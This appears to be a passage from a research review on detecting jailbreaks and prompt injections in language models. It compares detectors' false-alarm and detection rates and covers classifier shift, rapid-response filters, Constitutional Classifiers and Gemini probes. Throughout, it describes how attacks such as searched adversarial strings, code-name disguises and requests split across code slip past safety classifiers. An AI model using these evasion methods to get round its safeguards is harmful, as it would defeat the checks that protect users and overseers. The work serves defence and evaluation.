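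Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking. They had to adapt HiddenDetect, which its designers built for models that also accept images, and they made their own versions of GradSafe for every model except Llama-2.

### Thresholds set on tidy prompts

In several of their tests, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using Dolly, a set of well-formed questions and instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues also used Dolly, choosing thresholds that should flag 5% of its prompts. They then applied those thresholds to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. The table shows the percentage of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

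| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

Only one of the 20 combinations kept false alarms within the 5% target. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, MTK on Mistral would raise about 27,000 false alarms instead of the intended 5,000. The thresholds came from only 200 prompts, so chance could push the rate up to about 9%, but most of the rates are higher. A threshold from an equally small sample of ToxicChat also gave MTK fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the target.

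MTK and the probe exceeded the target partly because 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts come from Dolly. New Dolly prompts resemble them and get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. GradSafe and the perplexity filter don't use these references, so there must be another reason they exceeded it, perhaps that real users write less tidily.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead of Dolly brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector then missed many more attacks. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught 39 of 42 prompts (93%) from nanoGCG, an attack that adds a string found by automatic search. Zhang and colleagues reported a similar rate, 95%, for a similar attack. With the ToxicChat threshold, MTK caught 18 of the 42, and its average detection rate across all twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.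 ToxicChat only approximates the traffic of any particular service.

### A high AUROC with almost nothing caught

Results also differ widely between families, which the average does not show. The table lists MTK's AUROC for some families, followed by the percentage of attacks MTK caught with the 5% threshold from ToxicChat.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template plus searched string) | 0.942 / 11.4 | 0.918 / 0.2 | 0.981 / 100 | 0.850 / 2.6 |
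| Zulu (translation) | 0.902 / 3.4 | 0.975 / 75.2 | 0.958 / 68.8 | 0.866 / 10.8 |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 / 93.6 | 0.984 / 95.6 | 0.925 / 10.8 | 0.961 / 74.4 |
| DrAttack (split requests) | 0.922 / 58.4 | 0.960 / 86.2 | 0.928 / 12.4 | 0.957 / 78.8 |
| PAIR (refined by another model) | 0.936 / 76.8 | 0.956 / 82.8 | 0.977 / 90.6 | 0.939 / 72.6 |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935 / 57.0 | 0.962 / 74.2 | 0.943 / 60.8 | 0.912 / 55.4 |

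On Llama-3, MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but catches one prompt in 500. This can happen when a small share of benign prompts score higher than the attacks. With 1,000 benign prompts and 100 attacks, for example, 80 benign prompts might score higher than every attack and the other 920 lower. A random attack would then outrank a random benign prompt 92% of the time, so the AUROC would be 0.92. But a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts would flag only the 50 highest-scoring ones and miss every attack. The threshold would have to flag 8% of benign prompts to catch the attacks.

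Similarly, on Llama-2, MTK went from catching 11.4% of SAA prompts to all of them as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would have meant catching about 63% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Instead, SAA's scores are bunched just below the threshold.

The published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, which might explain the bunching. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new prompts, each with a different request, and MTK still caught only 0.7% of them on Llama-3 and 11.2% on Llama-2. When they removed the string found by search from the end of each prompt, the figures rose to 96.9% and 93.5%, so on these models the string was preventing MTK from detecting the attack. They reused existing strings, and an attacker who searched for a new one for each request might do better.

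Lowering the threshold slightly would have solved the SAA problem on Llama-2, but it would also have caused about 2,200 more false alarms per 100,000 prompts. Nobody would know to lower it without first having examples of SAA, and a detector meant for unseen attacks has to work without them.

### Different detectors, different gaps

At a false-positive rate of 1%, all the detectors missed most attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector caught, averaged over the twelve families, with thresholds set to target false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

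| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5 / 57.0 | 17.4 / 74.2 | 16.0 / 60.8 | 36.9 / 55.4 |
| GradSafe | 22.0 / 69.7 | 20.0 / 64.6 | 17.8 / 35.0 | 21.3 / 41.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9 / 48.8 | 1.2 / 8.5 | 0.8 / 9.4 | 26.8 / 52.9 |
| Linear probe | 36.3 / 70.5 | 41.6 / 68.3 | 28.6 / 50.6 | 18.8 / 40.3 |
| Perplexity filter | 17.1 / 25.2 | 16.0 / 23.3 | 12.3 / 21.3 | 8.5 / 12.1 |

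At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the simple probe did best on three of the four models, and its highest average was 41.6%. MTK did best on Vicuna, but its actual false-positive rate there was 2%. At a 5% target, MTK did best on every model except Llama-2.

No detector handled SAA well on every model. At 5%, GradSafe caught 81.2% of SAA prompts on Llama-2 but only 1.2% on Mistral, where MTK caught them all. HiddenDetect caught almost none on any model. On Llama-3 its AUROC for SAA was only 0.09, which means it usually scored SAA prompts as less suspicious than benign ones. This may be because it looks for signs of refusal, which jailbreaks are meant to suppress. Lowering the threshold on Llama-3 wouldn't help, because catching most SAA prompts would mean flagging nearly all benign ones too.

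The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, even at 1%. The searched string that hides SAA from MTK on the Llama models probably also makes the text very improbable. The filter caught little else, because most of the other attacks use ordinary language. Without SAA, its averages on those three models at 1% would fall from 12–17% to 4–10%. On Vicuna, it caught only a quarter of SAA prompts.

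### Teaching MTK about one attack

If MTK misses SAA because its reference bank contains nothing similar, adding similar prompts should help. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts shaped like SAA, none of them from the test set. They then refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold to 5%. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with ordinary harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of SAA prompts caught, followed by the average for the other eleven families. Each figure is the mean across three banks.

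| Reference bank | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 / 61.0 | 0.2 / 78.5 | 43.8 / 47.2 | 1.1 / 56.3 |
| Ordinary replacements | 0.0 / 55.5 | 0.2 / 78.9 | 35.7 / 41.7 | 0.9 / 55.9 |
| SAA-like replacements | 70.6 / 56.4 | 100 / 72.7 | 32.4 / 9.5 | 100 / 49.2 |

On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from almost zero to 100%, while the average for the other families fell by about six points. With two variants of the SAA-like prompts, SAA detection was also 100%, and the other families averaged 72.8% with one variant and 76.2% with the other. Assuming the other eleven families are equally common, the change would catch more attacks overall only if SAA made up more than about 5% of all attacks.

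The trade-off varied by model. On Llama-2, detection of the other families was no worse than with the ordinary replacements, so the improvement on SAA seems not to have reduced detection elsewhere. On Mistral, detection of the other families fell sharply to 9.5%. SAA detection fell too, although most of that drop also occurred with the ordinary replacements.

The formula for r explains the gain. On Llama-3, SAA prompts originally had fewer malicious references near them than benign prompts did, so they did not look suspicious. After the change, all 200 new references might be closer to an SAA prompt than any benign reference is, which would raise r from about 5.5 to 205.5.

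The new references could make other attacks harder to detect in two ways. They replaced ordinary harmful requests, so another attack has fewer malicious neighbours to raise its score. They may also lie close to some harmless prompts and raise those prompts' scores. Suppose an attack scores higher than all but 30 of 1,000 benign prompts, so a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts catches it. If the new references lift another 50 benign prompts above it, 80 now score higher. The threshold then has to rise, and the detector misses the attack even though the attack's score hasn't changed. Tehabsim and colleagues did not measure how much each effect contributed, but the second seems more likely to explain the collapse on Mistral, where 600 of the 800 malicious references were still in place.

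Chance changes to the bank can matter this much too. When the researchers drew new reference prompts from the same sources, keeping the test prompts and the forest's random settings fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The 100% in the earlier table came from the random seed set in MTK's published code, while the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%. On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC for SAA depended strongly on how many of three badly formatted entries were in the bank.

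Zhang and colleagues had also varied the bank and reported consistently strong results, but they looked only at AUROC, and even that changed noticeably. With harmful references from one dataset, average AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.929 when the benign references came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

### The best detector changes with the test

Text classifiers show the same inconsistency. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of them on 694 prompts from three datasets and chose each threshold on similar prompts. They then tested the classifiers, with those thresholds fixed, on three collections from other sources:

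- 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions.
- 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts that contain typical attack words such as "ignore".
- 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts from a standard benchmark.

The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts. Each figure is the mean of three training runs on different splits of the data.

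| Classifier | Familiar sources | Harmful requests | Injections and alarming harmless prompts | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.595 | 0.496 | 0.808 | 0.673 |
| Sentence meaning plus hand-written rules | 0.843 | 0.726 | 0.645 | 0.730 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.748 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| DeBERTa | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.731 | 0.637 |

A different classifier comes first in each column. DeBERTa's lead on harmful requests is far smaller than the variation between training runs, so it means little. The word-frequency classifier was the worst of the four on familiar sources and on harmful requests, but the best on the collection with harmless prompts that sound alarming. Akinrele and Gowda think the injections in that collection use distinctive words, which would favour a method based only on word frequency.

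With only 190 benign prompts to train on, these classifiers had little chance to learn which alarming words can be harmless. But LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that was not trained on this data, was just as inconsistent. It scored 0.724 on the standard injections and 0.454 on the collection that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, where it caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

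At a 1% false-positive rate, the best classifiers caught only a minority of attacks from new sources. DeBERTa caught 34% of the harmful requests and 10% of the standard injections. Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration, meaning the scores don't match real probabilities, but they didn't test for it. They suggest temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw scores by the same number. This wouldn't change the order of the prompts, so it couldn't change the share of attacks caught at exactly 1%. That share was low because the classifiers ranked too many harmless prompts above the attacks.

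### Small classifiers on new sources

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked whether lightweight classifiers that count words and letter sequences could replace language models as jailbreak detectors. They collected about 43,500 prompts from nine sources. In one test, they drew both the training and test data from all nine sources. In another, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five.

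The second test set has 3,196 attacks and only 100 benign prompts, so a program that flags everything gets an F1 score of 0.985. Judging a detector therefore also requires the share of benign prompts it flags, which can be calculated from the published precision and recall for most rows of the table.

| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | New attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
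|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on word counts | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27% | 7% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% | 3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.645 | 48% | 19% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.974 | 0.795 | 67% | 21% |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 0.960 | 0.981 | 98% | 42% |
| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 100% | 100% |

All five classifiers looked almost equally good on the sources they were trained on. On new sources, the two that count words missed nearly three quarters of the attacks. Majhi and colleagues explain that such classifiers give almost no weight to words they never saw in training. The kind of attack also changed, since the new sources include the direct requests of AdvBench and HarmBench, while the training sources contained many jailbreaks.

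Majhi and colleagues conclude that Mamba, a small language model with an unusual design, recognises the intent behind new attacks. However, it also flagged 42 of the 100 benign prompts. The team used the same trained model for every test, including one with disguised text, and its training data included disguised versions of prompts from all nine sources. Mamba may therefore have trained on the sources that were supposed to be new to it.

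Training on all nine sources makes the test much easier. Gemma's F1 score on the five "new" sources rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when it trained on the mixed collection, which probably contained most of the test prompts. LightGBM's score on these sources rose from 0.412 to 0.991 in an appendix, apparently after the same mixed training. This lightweight classifier could recognise the attacks well once it had trained on similar ones.

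### Joining detectors together

Because the detectors miss different attacks, a combination might do better than any of them alone. The simplest rule is to flag a prompt if any detector flags it. On Llama-3, MTK at its 5% threshold flagged 3.2% of benign prompts and missed nearly all SAA prompts, while the perplexity filter at its 1% threshold flagged 1.0% of benign prompts and caught every SAA prompt. Together they would flag at most 4.2% of benign prompts and catch at least 82.5% of attacks on average, compared with 74.2% for MTK alone and 75% to 78% for MTK with SAA-like references in its bank. The combination would also catch at least as many attacks from every other family as MTK alone. Tehabsim and colleagues did not test this combination, but the bounds follow from their results.

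On Vicuna, the same pair would be guaranteed to catch only 57%, up from 55%, because the filter misses most SAA prompts there. The pair's success on Llama-3 also depends on a filter that happens to be very good at catching the one family MTK misses.

Adding detectors can quickly increase false alarms. Five detectors that each flag 5% of benign prompts will together flag between 5% and 25%, depending on how much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, the total is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. To keep the total near 5%, each detector could flag only about 1% of benign prompts. At that rate, none of the detectors that read internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms but miss any attack that only one of them catches.

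The detectors can also run in sequence. Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline that passes a prompt to Mamba only when LightGBM's confidence is low. On the new sources, LightGBM and a simple pattern filter caught 889 of the 3,196 attacks. Adding Mamba raised this to 1,286, although Mamba alone caught more than 3,100. LightGBM had labelled most of the missed attacks benign with high confidence, so Mamba never received them. But the pipeline flagged only 7 of the 100 benign prompts, far fewer than Mamba alone.

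Experiments on combined defences have found modest gains. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests MTK as a guardrail, alone and with a monitor called Persist-3, on ten held-out sources of attacks. Of 1,729 attacks that had originally succeeded, the pair stopped 163 more than MTK did alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an attack that got through a stack of seven defences for 2.3% of the harmful behaviours tested, compared with 3.0% for the strongest defence alone. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

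## Specialising by attack or by type of harm

None of the five detectors covered all twelve families of jailbreak, and combining detectors has helped only a little so far. A developer can narrow the task by building a filter for each attack as it appears. Alternatively, the developer can pick a few kinds of harm, such as help with making chemical weapons, and flag any request or reply that involves them, however the attacker words the prompt.

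An attack detector checks whether someone has written or altered an input to subvert the model, and a harm detector checks whether a request or reply contains something the developer has forbidden. A plain request for instructions on making a nerve agent is harmful but involves no trick, while a long role-play prompt that gets a model to swear is a jailbreak that does hardly any harm.

### Naming the attack

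Building a filter for each attack makes most sense if attacks leave different traces. In *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022), Xie, Brophy and colleagues (a different group from GradSafe's designers) tested this by training a classifier to identify which attack had altered a text. They expected many attackers to use public tools instead of inventing their own methods.

Their dataset, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark (TCAB), has about 1.5 million successful attacks. They ran twelve attack programs, including TextFooler, BAE and DeepWordBug, against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another language model of that period. The original texts came from six datasets: one of tweets about climate change, two of film reviews and three of online comments. In the comment datasets, the attacks were meant to get abuse past a classifier. Two of the programs were versions of the same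 attack, so the researchers merged them, which left eleven attack classes and one class for unaltered text.

The classifier started from BERT's representation of the text and added three groups of measurements:

- Properties of the text, such as word length and the number of unusual characters.
- The probability of each word in its context, according to a language model.
- The victim model's confidence, activations and gradients.

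It chose the right class for 45% to 71% of texts, compared with 8.3% for guessing, and distinguished attacked texts from unaltered ones with 84% to 97% accuracy. The added measurements helped more with identifying the attack than with detecting it.

The added measurements matter less with a better text model. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on the attacked texts. For attacks on RoBERTa, BERT alone averaged 90.6% accuracy at detecting attacks and 61.7% at identifying which attack was used. Adding the measurements raised these averages to 93.0% and 68.3%.

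The classifier's mistakes suggest that some of the traces come from the software used to run the attacks. Xie and colleagues found that the classifier attributed about a quarter of the texts from FasterGenetic, a word-level attack, to TextFooler, which came from the same library, TextAttack. It rarely confused FasterGenetic with Genetic, which came from another library, OpenAttack, although both attacks search for substitute words with a genetic algorithm. An attacker who wrote a new version of the same attack might therefore leave a different trace.

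Xie and colleagues tested attack shift by leaving one attack out of training and measuring how well the classifier distinguished texts altered by that attack from unaltered ones. They did this for three attacks on RoBERTa: Pruthi and colleagues' misspellings, FasterGenetic, and VIPER, which swaps letters for similar-looking ones. The version built from decision trees averaged 86% accuracy, so its false-positive rate and its share of missed attacks added up to about 28%. Accuracy ranged from 66% for VIPER on news-site comments to 98% for the misspellings on a set of hateful posts. The training data still included attacks similar to each one left out. For example, DeepWordBug misspells words, as Pruthi and colleagues' attack does.

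Leaving out a victim model had a similar effect, with 87% accuracy at detecting attacks and 57% at naming them. Xie and colleagues did not test dataset shift, and write that they had to train on each dataset to name the attacks in it.

These results show that attacks leave different traces, but attacks can also share one. The tests on left-out attacks suggest that they do, at least among attacks that resemble one another. TCAB contains no jailbreaks or prompt injections, so it can't show whether those share the trace.

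Many of the attacks in TCAB changed the text's meaning, as some of BAE's did in Yin and colleagues' tests. Asthana and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge a sample, and only 51% of the altered sentiment texts and 81% of the altered abusive comments kept their original label. A detector trained on such examples partly learns to recognise edited text, whether or not the edit caused the classifier to make a mistake.

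Xie and colleagues acknowledge that blocking an attack doesn't require identifying it. They see identification mainly as a way to learn about the attacker. If many accounts on a social network use the same attack, they may belong to one campaign. Identification would be an unreliable way to choose a specialised defence for a single text, because even the later classifiers picked the wrong class about a third of the time.

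### Learning from the first examples

A developer can train a filter on a new jailbreak after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples this takes, using six jailbreak strategies that included conversations that escalate gradually, requests in cipher, and prompts filled with examples of a model complying.

For each strategy, they gave a language model one or more successful prompts and had it write 1,000 similar ones with other harmful aims. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a filter that reads the user's prompt, on the originals, the imitations and ordinary prompts. With one original per strategy, this cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on new prompts of the same form and by 93.6% on variants that the filter had not trained on. The average success rate across both tests was about 1.3% with the full set of imitations and 12% without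 any.

The variants closely resembled the training examples. In the cipher strategy, for instance, the filter trained on a letter-shifting cipher and number codes, and the variant used Morse code. Peng and colleagues did not test the filter on a seventh strategy it had no examples of. Their results therefore support the claim that one method works on many attacks after refitting, but don't show that the refitted filter would recognise a new kind of attack.

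Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been before training, and refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and the researchers suspect that the filter partly adapted to that collection. MTK's thresholds, which were set on Dolly, show how badly a threshold calibrated on one dataset can work for other users.

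Rapid response also can't begin until someone notices a successful attack. Suppose people use a new jailbreak ten times an hour and it always works. If the developer takes a week to notice and another 20 hours to update the filter, the model gives 1,680 harmful replies before the developer notices and 200 more before the update. Halving the time to notice would prevent 840 replies, while halving the time to update would prevent only 100.

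Peng and colleagues assume the developer can recognise harmful replies after sending them. They warn that rapid response may not be enough where a single reply could do great damage. Rapid response suits harms that need many replies over a long period, because the developer has time to step in.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor has since used a similar method in a product, to update a filter with 1.7 billion parameters. Adapting the filter to a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over. But an update starts only after Sangfor's staff have confirmed the threat and, for a new jailbreak technique, collected at least 30 examples.

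Sangfor's system uses different kinds of examples for new attacks and new harms. For a new jailbreak technique, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, a language model works out the rewriting rules and applies them to both harmful and harmless requests. The filter can then learn that classical Chinese isn't dangerous in itself. For a new harm, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples are about the same subject, so the filter can't just flag every mention of gambling.

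A new harm may use ordinary language, so nothing about its form looks suspicious. To find such harms, the system measures how far each conversation lies from its ten nearest training examples in meaning:

s(x) = the average of 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) over the ten nearest examples x′

Here φ turns a text into a vector. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data and groups similar ones. Staff review a group only when it has at least 30 conversations, so a rare but serious harm could go unreviewed for a long time.

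Other projects try to find attacks sooner. *JailbreaksOverTime* uses ten months of dated prompts to test a detector that trains on one month of human labels and then on its own labels. It matched a detector trained on human labels throughout. A separate monitor looks for new jailbreaks by extracting the reusable part of a prompt and testing whether it gets harmful replies. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) collects jailbreaks published online and reports a detection rate of 93.9% across ten strategies. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter against a program that keeps generating new attacks, and the filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content on nine benchmarks. These methods could shorten the delay, but an attacker may still find a jailbreak first and keep it secret.

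### Writing down what is forbidden

A harm detector could stop attacks that nobody has seen before. Whatever trick an attacker uses to get instructions for making a weapon, the instructions have to appear in the reply, where the detector could recognise them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built detectors on this principle at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. They then trained the detectors on requests and replies for each category, written by a language model that had not been trained to refuse.

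A harm detector is a text classifier, so attackers can try to fool it. In TCAB, DeepWordBug's misspellings fooled the classifiers on 99% of the abusive news-site comments they had originally recognised. Sharma and colleagues therefore add translations, paraphrases and versions disguised with known jailbreaks to the training data. They also use a language model to generate new attacks, and include a large amount of harmless text to limit false alarms.

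One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the reply as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, and between them they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict to use.

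A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts built with techniques left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. These were automated tests, and Sharma and colleagues used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may have raised the 95% somewhat. A version of the improved system covering all four types of weapon had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The 0.38-point increase and the 1.74% rate measure slightly different things, but they suggest that covering more kinds of harm causes more false alarms.

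The most successful attackers of the prototype often reworded a dangerous question as an innocent-looking one on a similar subject, or got very long replies that happened to contain enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues argue that the scores greatly overstated how useful many of these answers would have been. None of the successful attacks used well-known jailbreaks that stated a harmful aim openly.

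### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Forbidden instructions do have to appear in the reply, but they can take a form that a classifier doesn't recognise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past the earlier system. An attacker could scatter a request across pieces of code and ask the model to reassemble it, which got past the classifier that read prompts. An attacker could also tell the model to use innocent code names for chemicals, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt.

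These disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly without them, but only 32.3% with one attack and 49% with another. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Their solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It needed more computation, so they put a classifier that needed less in front of it to screen all the traffic. In the final system, an activation probe screens the exchanges first and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

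The table compares the four systems. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Extra computation, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
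| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found eight serious weaknesses in the three newer systems in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for the first system. This is fair evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. The evidence that the final system is the most robust is much weaker. Testers found one weakness in it in 198,000 attempts, and at the exchange classifier's rate they would have found one or two.

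Cunningham and colleagues' new design refused 0.05% of exchanges, or about 50 in 100,000, far fewer than the general-purpose detectors in earlier sections would refuse. They emphasise the fall from the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that fall didn't come from the new design.

In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Paid testers had also failed to find one for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside that programme later found one using automated tools and considerable effort. The failure of testers in one programme is therefore limited evidence that a more determined attacker would fail.

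The final system's probe also had to learn from replies that become harmful only partway through. The training data label a whole exchange as harmful, although its opening may be innocent. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly treating the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position t in the training loss by

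wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A position with a score of 5 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a score of −5, so the harmless opening hardly counts. In a harmless reply, the same rule heavily penalises any passage that the probe confidently calls harmful.

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, this probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Their errors were also less alike than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

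### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Limiting a detector to one harm doesn't protect it from dataset shift. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to isolate because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The probes read only the user's input, and most were trained only on short prompts and conversations.

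The table shows percentages for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked to judge the prompts directly. The long prompts contained a lot of code, and the long harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
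|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

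The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, which explains why it missed nearly every long attack. If a harmful request raises the scores of its 50 tokens by 10 each, the average over 900,000 tokens rises by less than 0.001. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the request.

Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt also has many more chances to contain a token with a high score. That probe caught every long attack and flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues got a better balance by computing a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and taking the highest:

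score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t

Here vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is its attention weight. A single odd token now matters less, but a short harmful passage still stands out. This change cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 3.0% without any training on long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but increased the training cost 22-fold.

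The results on known jailbreaks are good evidence that a harm detector can cover many attacks. The researchers trained the window probe on cyberattack requests but not on this set of jailbreaks, and it missed only 2.4% of requests disguised with published techniques. But it missed 42.5% of requests that a language model had rewritten as part of a story, compared with 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers kept only stories that still produced harmful replies, so the missed prompts were real attacks. Conversations that became harmful over several turns were also hard to detect, even though the training data contained some.

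The window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which handled only the uncertain cases, gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

### When there is no harmful content to find

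A harm detector covers many attacks only when they all aim at content that the developer can describe. In the altered film review from the beginning, "fully estranged from reality" is no more harmful than "totally estranged from reality", so a list of forbidden subjects would not reveal the attack. Catching word-level attacks on sentiment or news classifiers therefore still requires a detector that looks for the alteration or its effect on the victim model.

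The hidden line in the CV contains no dangerous request either, and Llama Guard caught only about a quarter of the indirect injections in Fomin's tests. A harm detector can stop an injection that contains a forbidden request, such as one for cyberattack code, but many injections useful to attackers are requests for a payment, a recommendation or a copy of an email.

A developer could add a rule against instructions from people who have no right to give them. That rule would forbid the applicant from writing the same words the recruiter is allowed to write, so the detector would need information about who wrote each part of the input. It would then be detecting an attack again, rather than a type of harm.

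## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Most of the scores so far come from fixed collections of attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector, can keep changing an attack until one version gets through. If a detector catches 99 of the 100 possible versions of an attack, it scores 99% on a collection of all 100, but an attacker who can try every version will always beat it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten image-attack detectors they examined. Fomin notes that Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve defences for language models in 2025.

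Only a proof can show that the next detector must fail, however many earlier ones have failed. Such a proof requires an exact statement of what the detector is supposed to achieve.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a detector that withstands every change up to a distance d can be used to build a classifier that withstands every change up to d/2. Detecting an altered text is therefore closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than it seems, given that a detector only has to flag the text.

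The proof treats the detector and the victim model as one system, D, which either rejects a text or accepts it and gives it a label. D is robust on a text x with the correct label y if it meets two conditions:

- D accepts x and labels it y.
- For every text within distance d of x, D either rejects that text or labels it y.

The new classifier, C, receives a text x̂ that somebody may have altered. If D accepts x̂, C returns D's label. If D rejects x̂, C searches the texts within distance d/2 of x̂ until it finds one that D accepts, and returns D's label for that text. If it finds none, C guesses a label.

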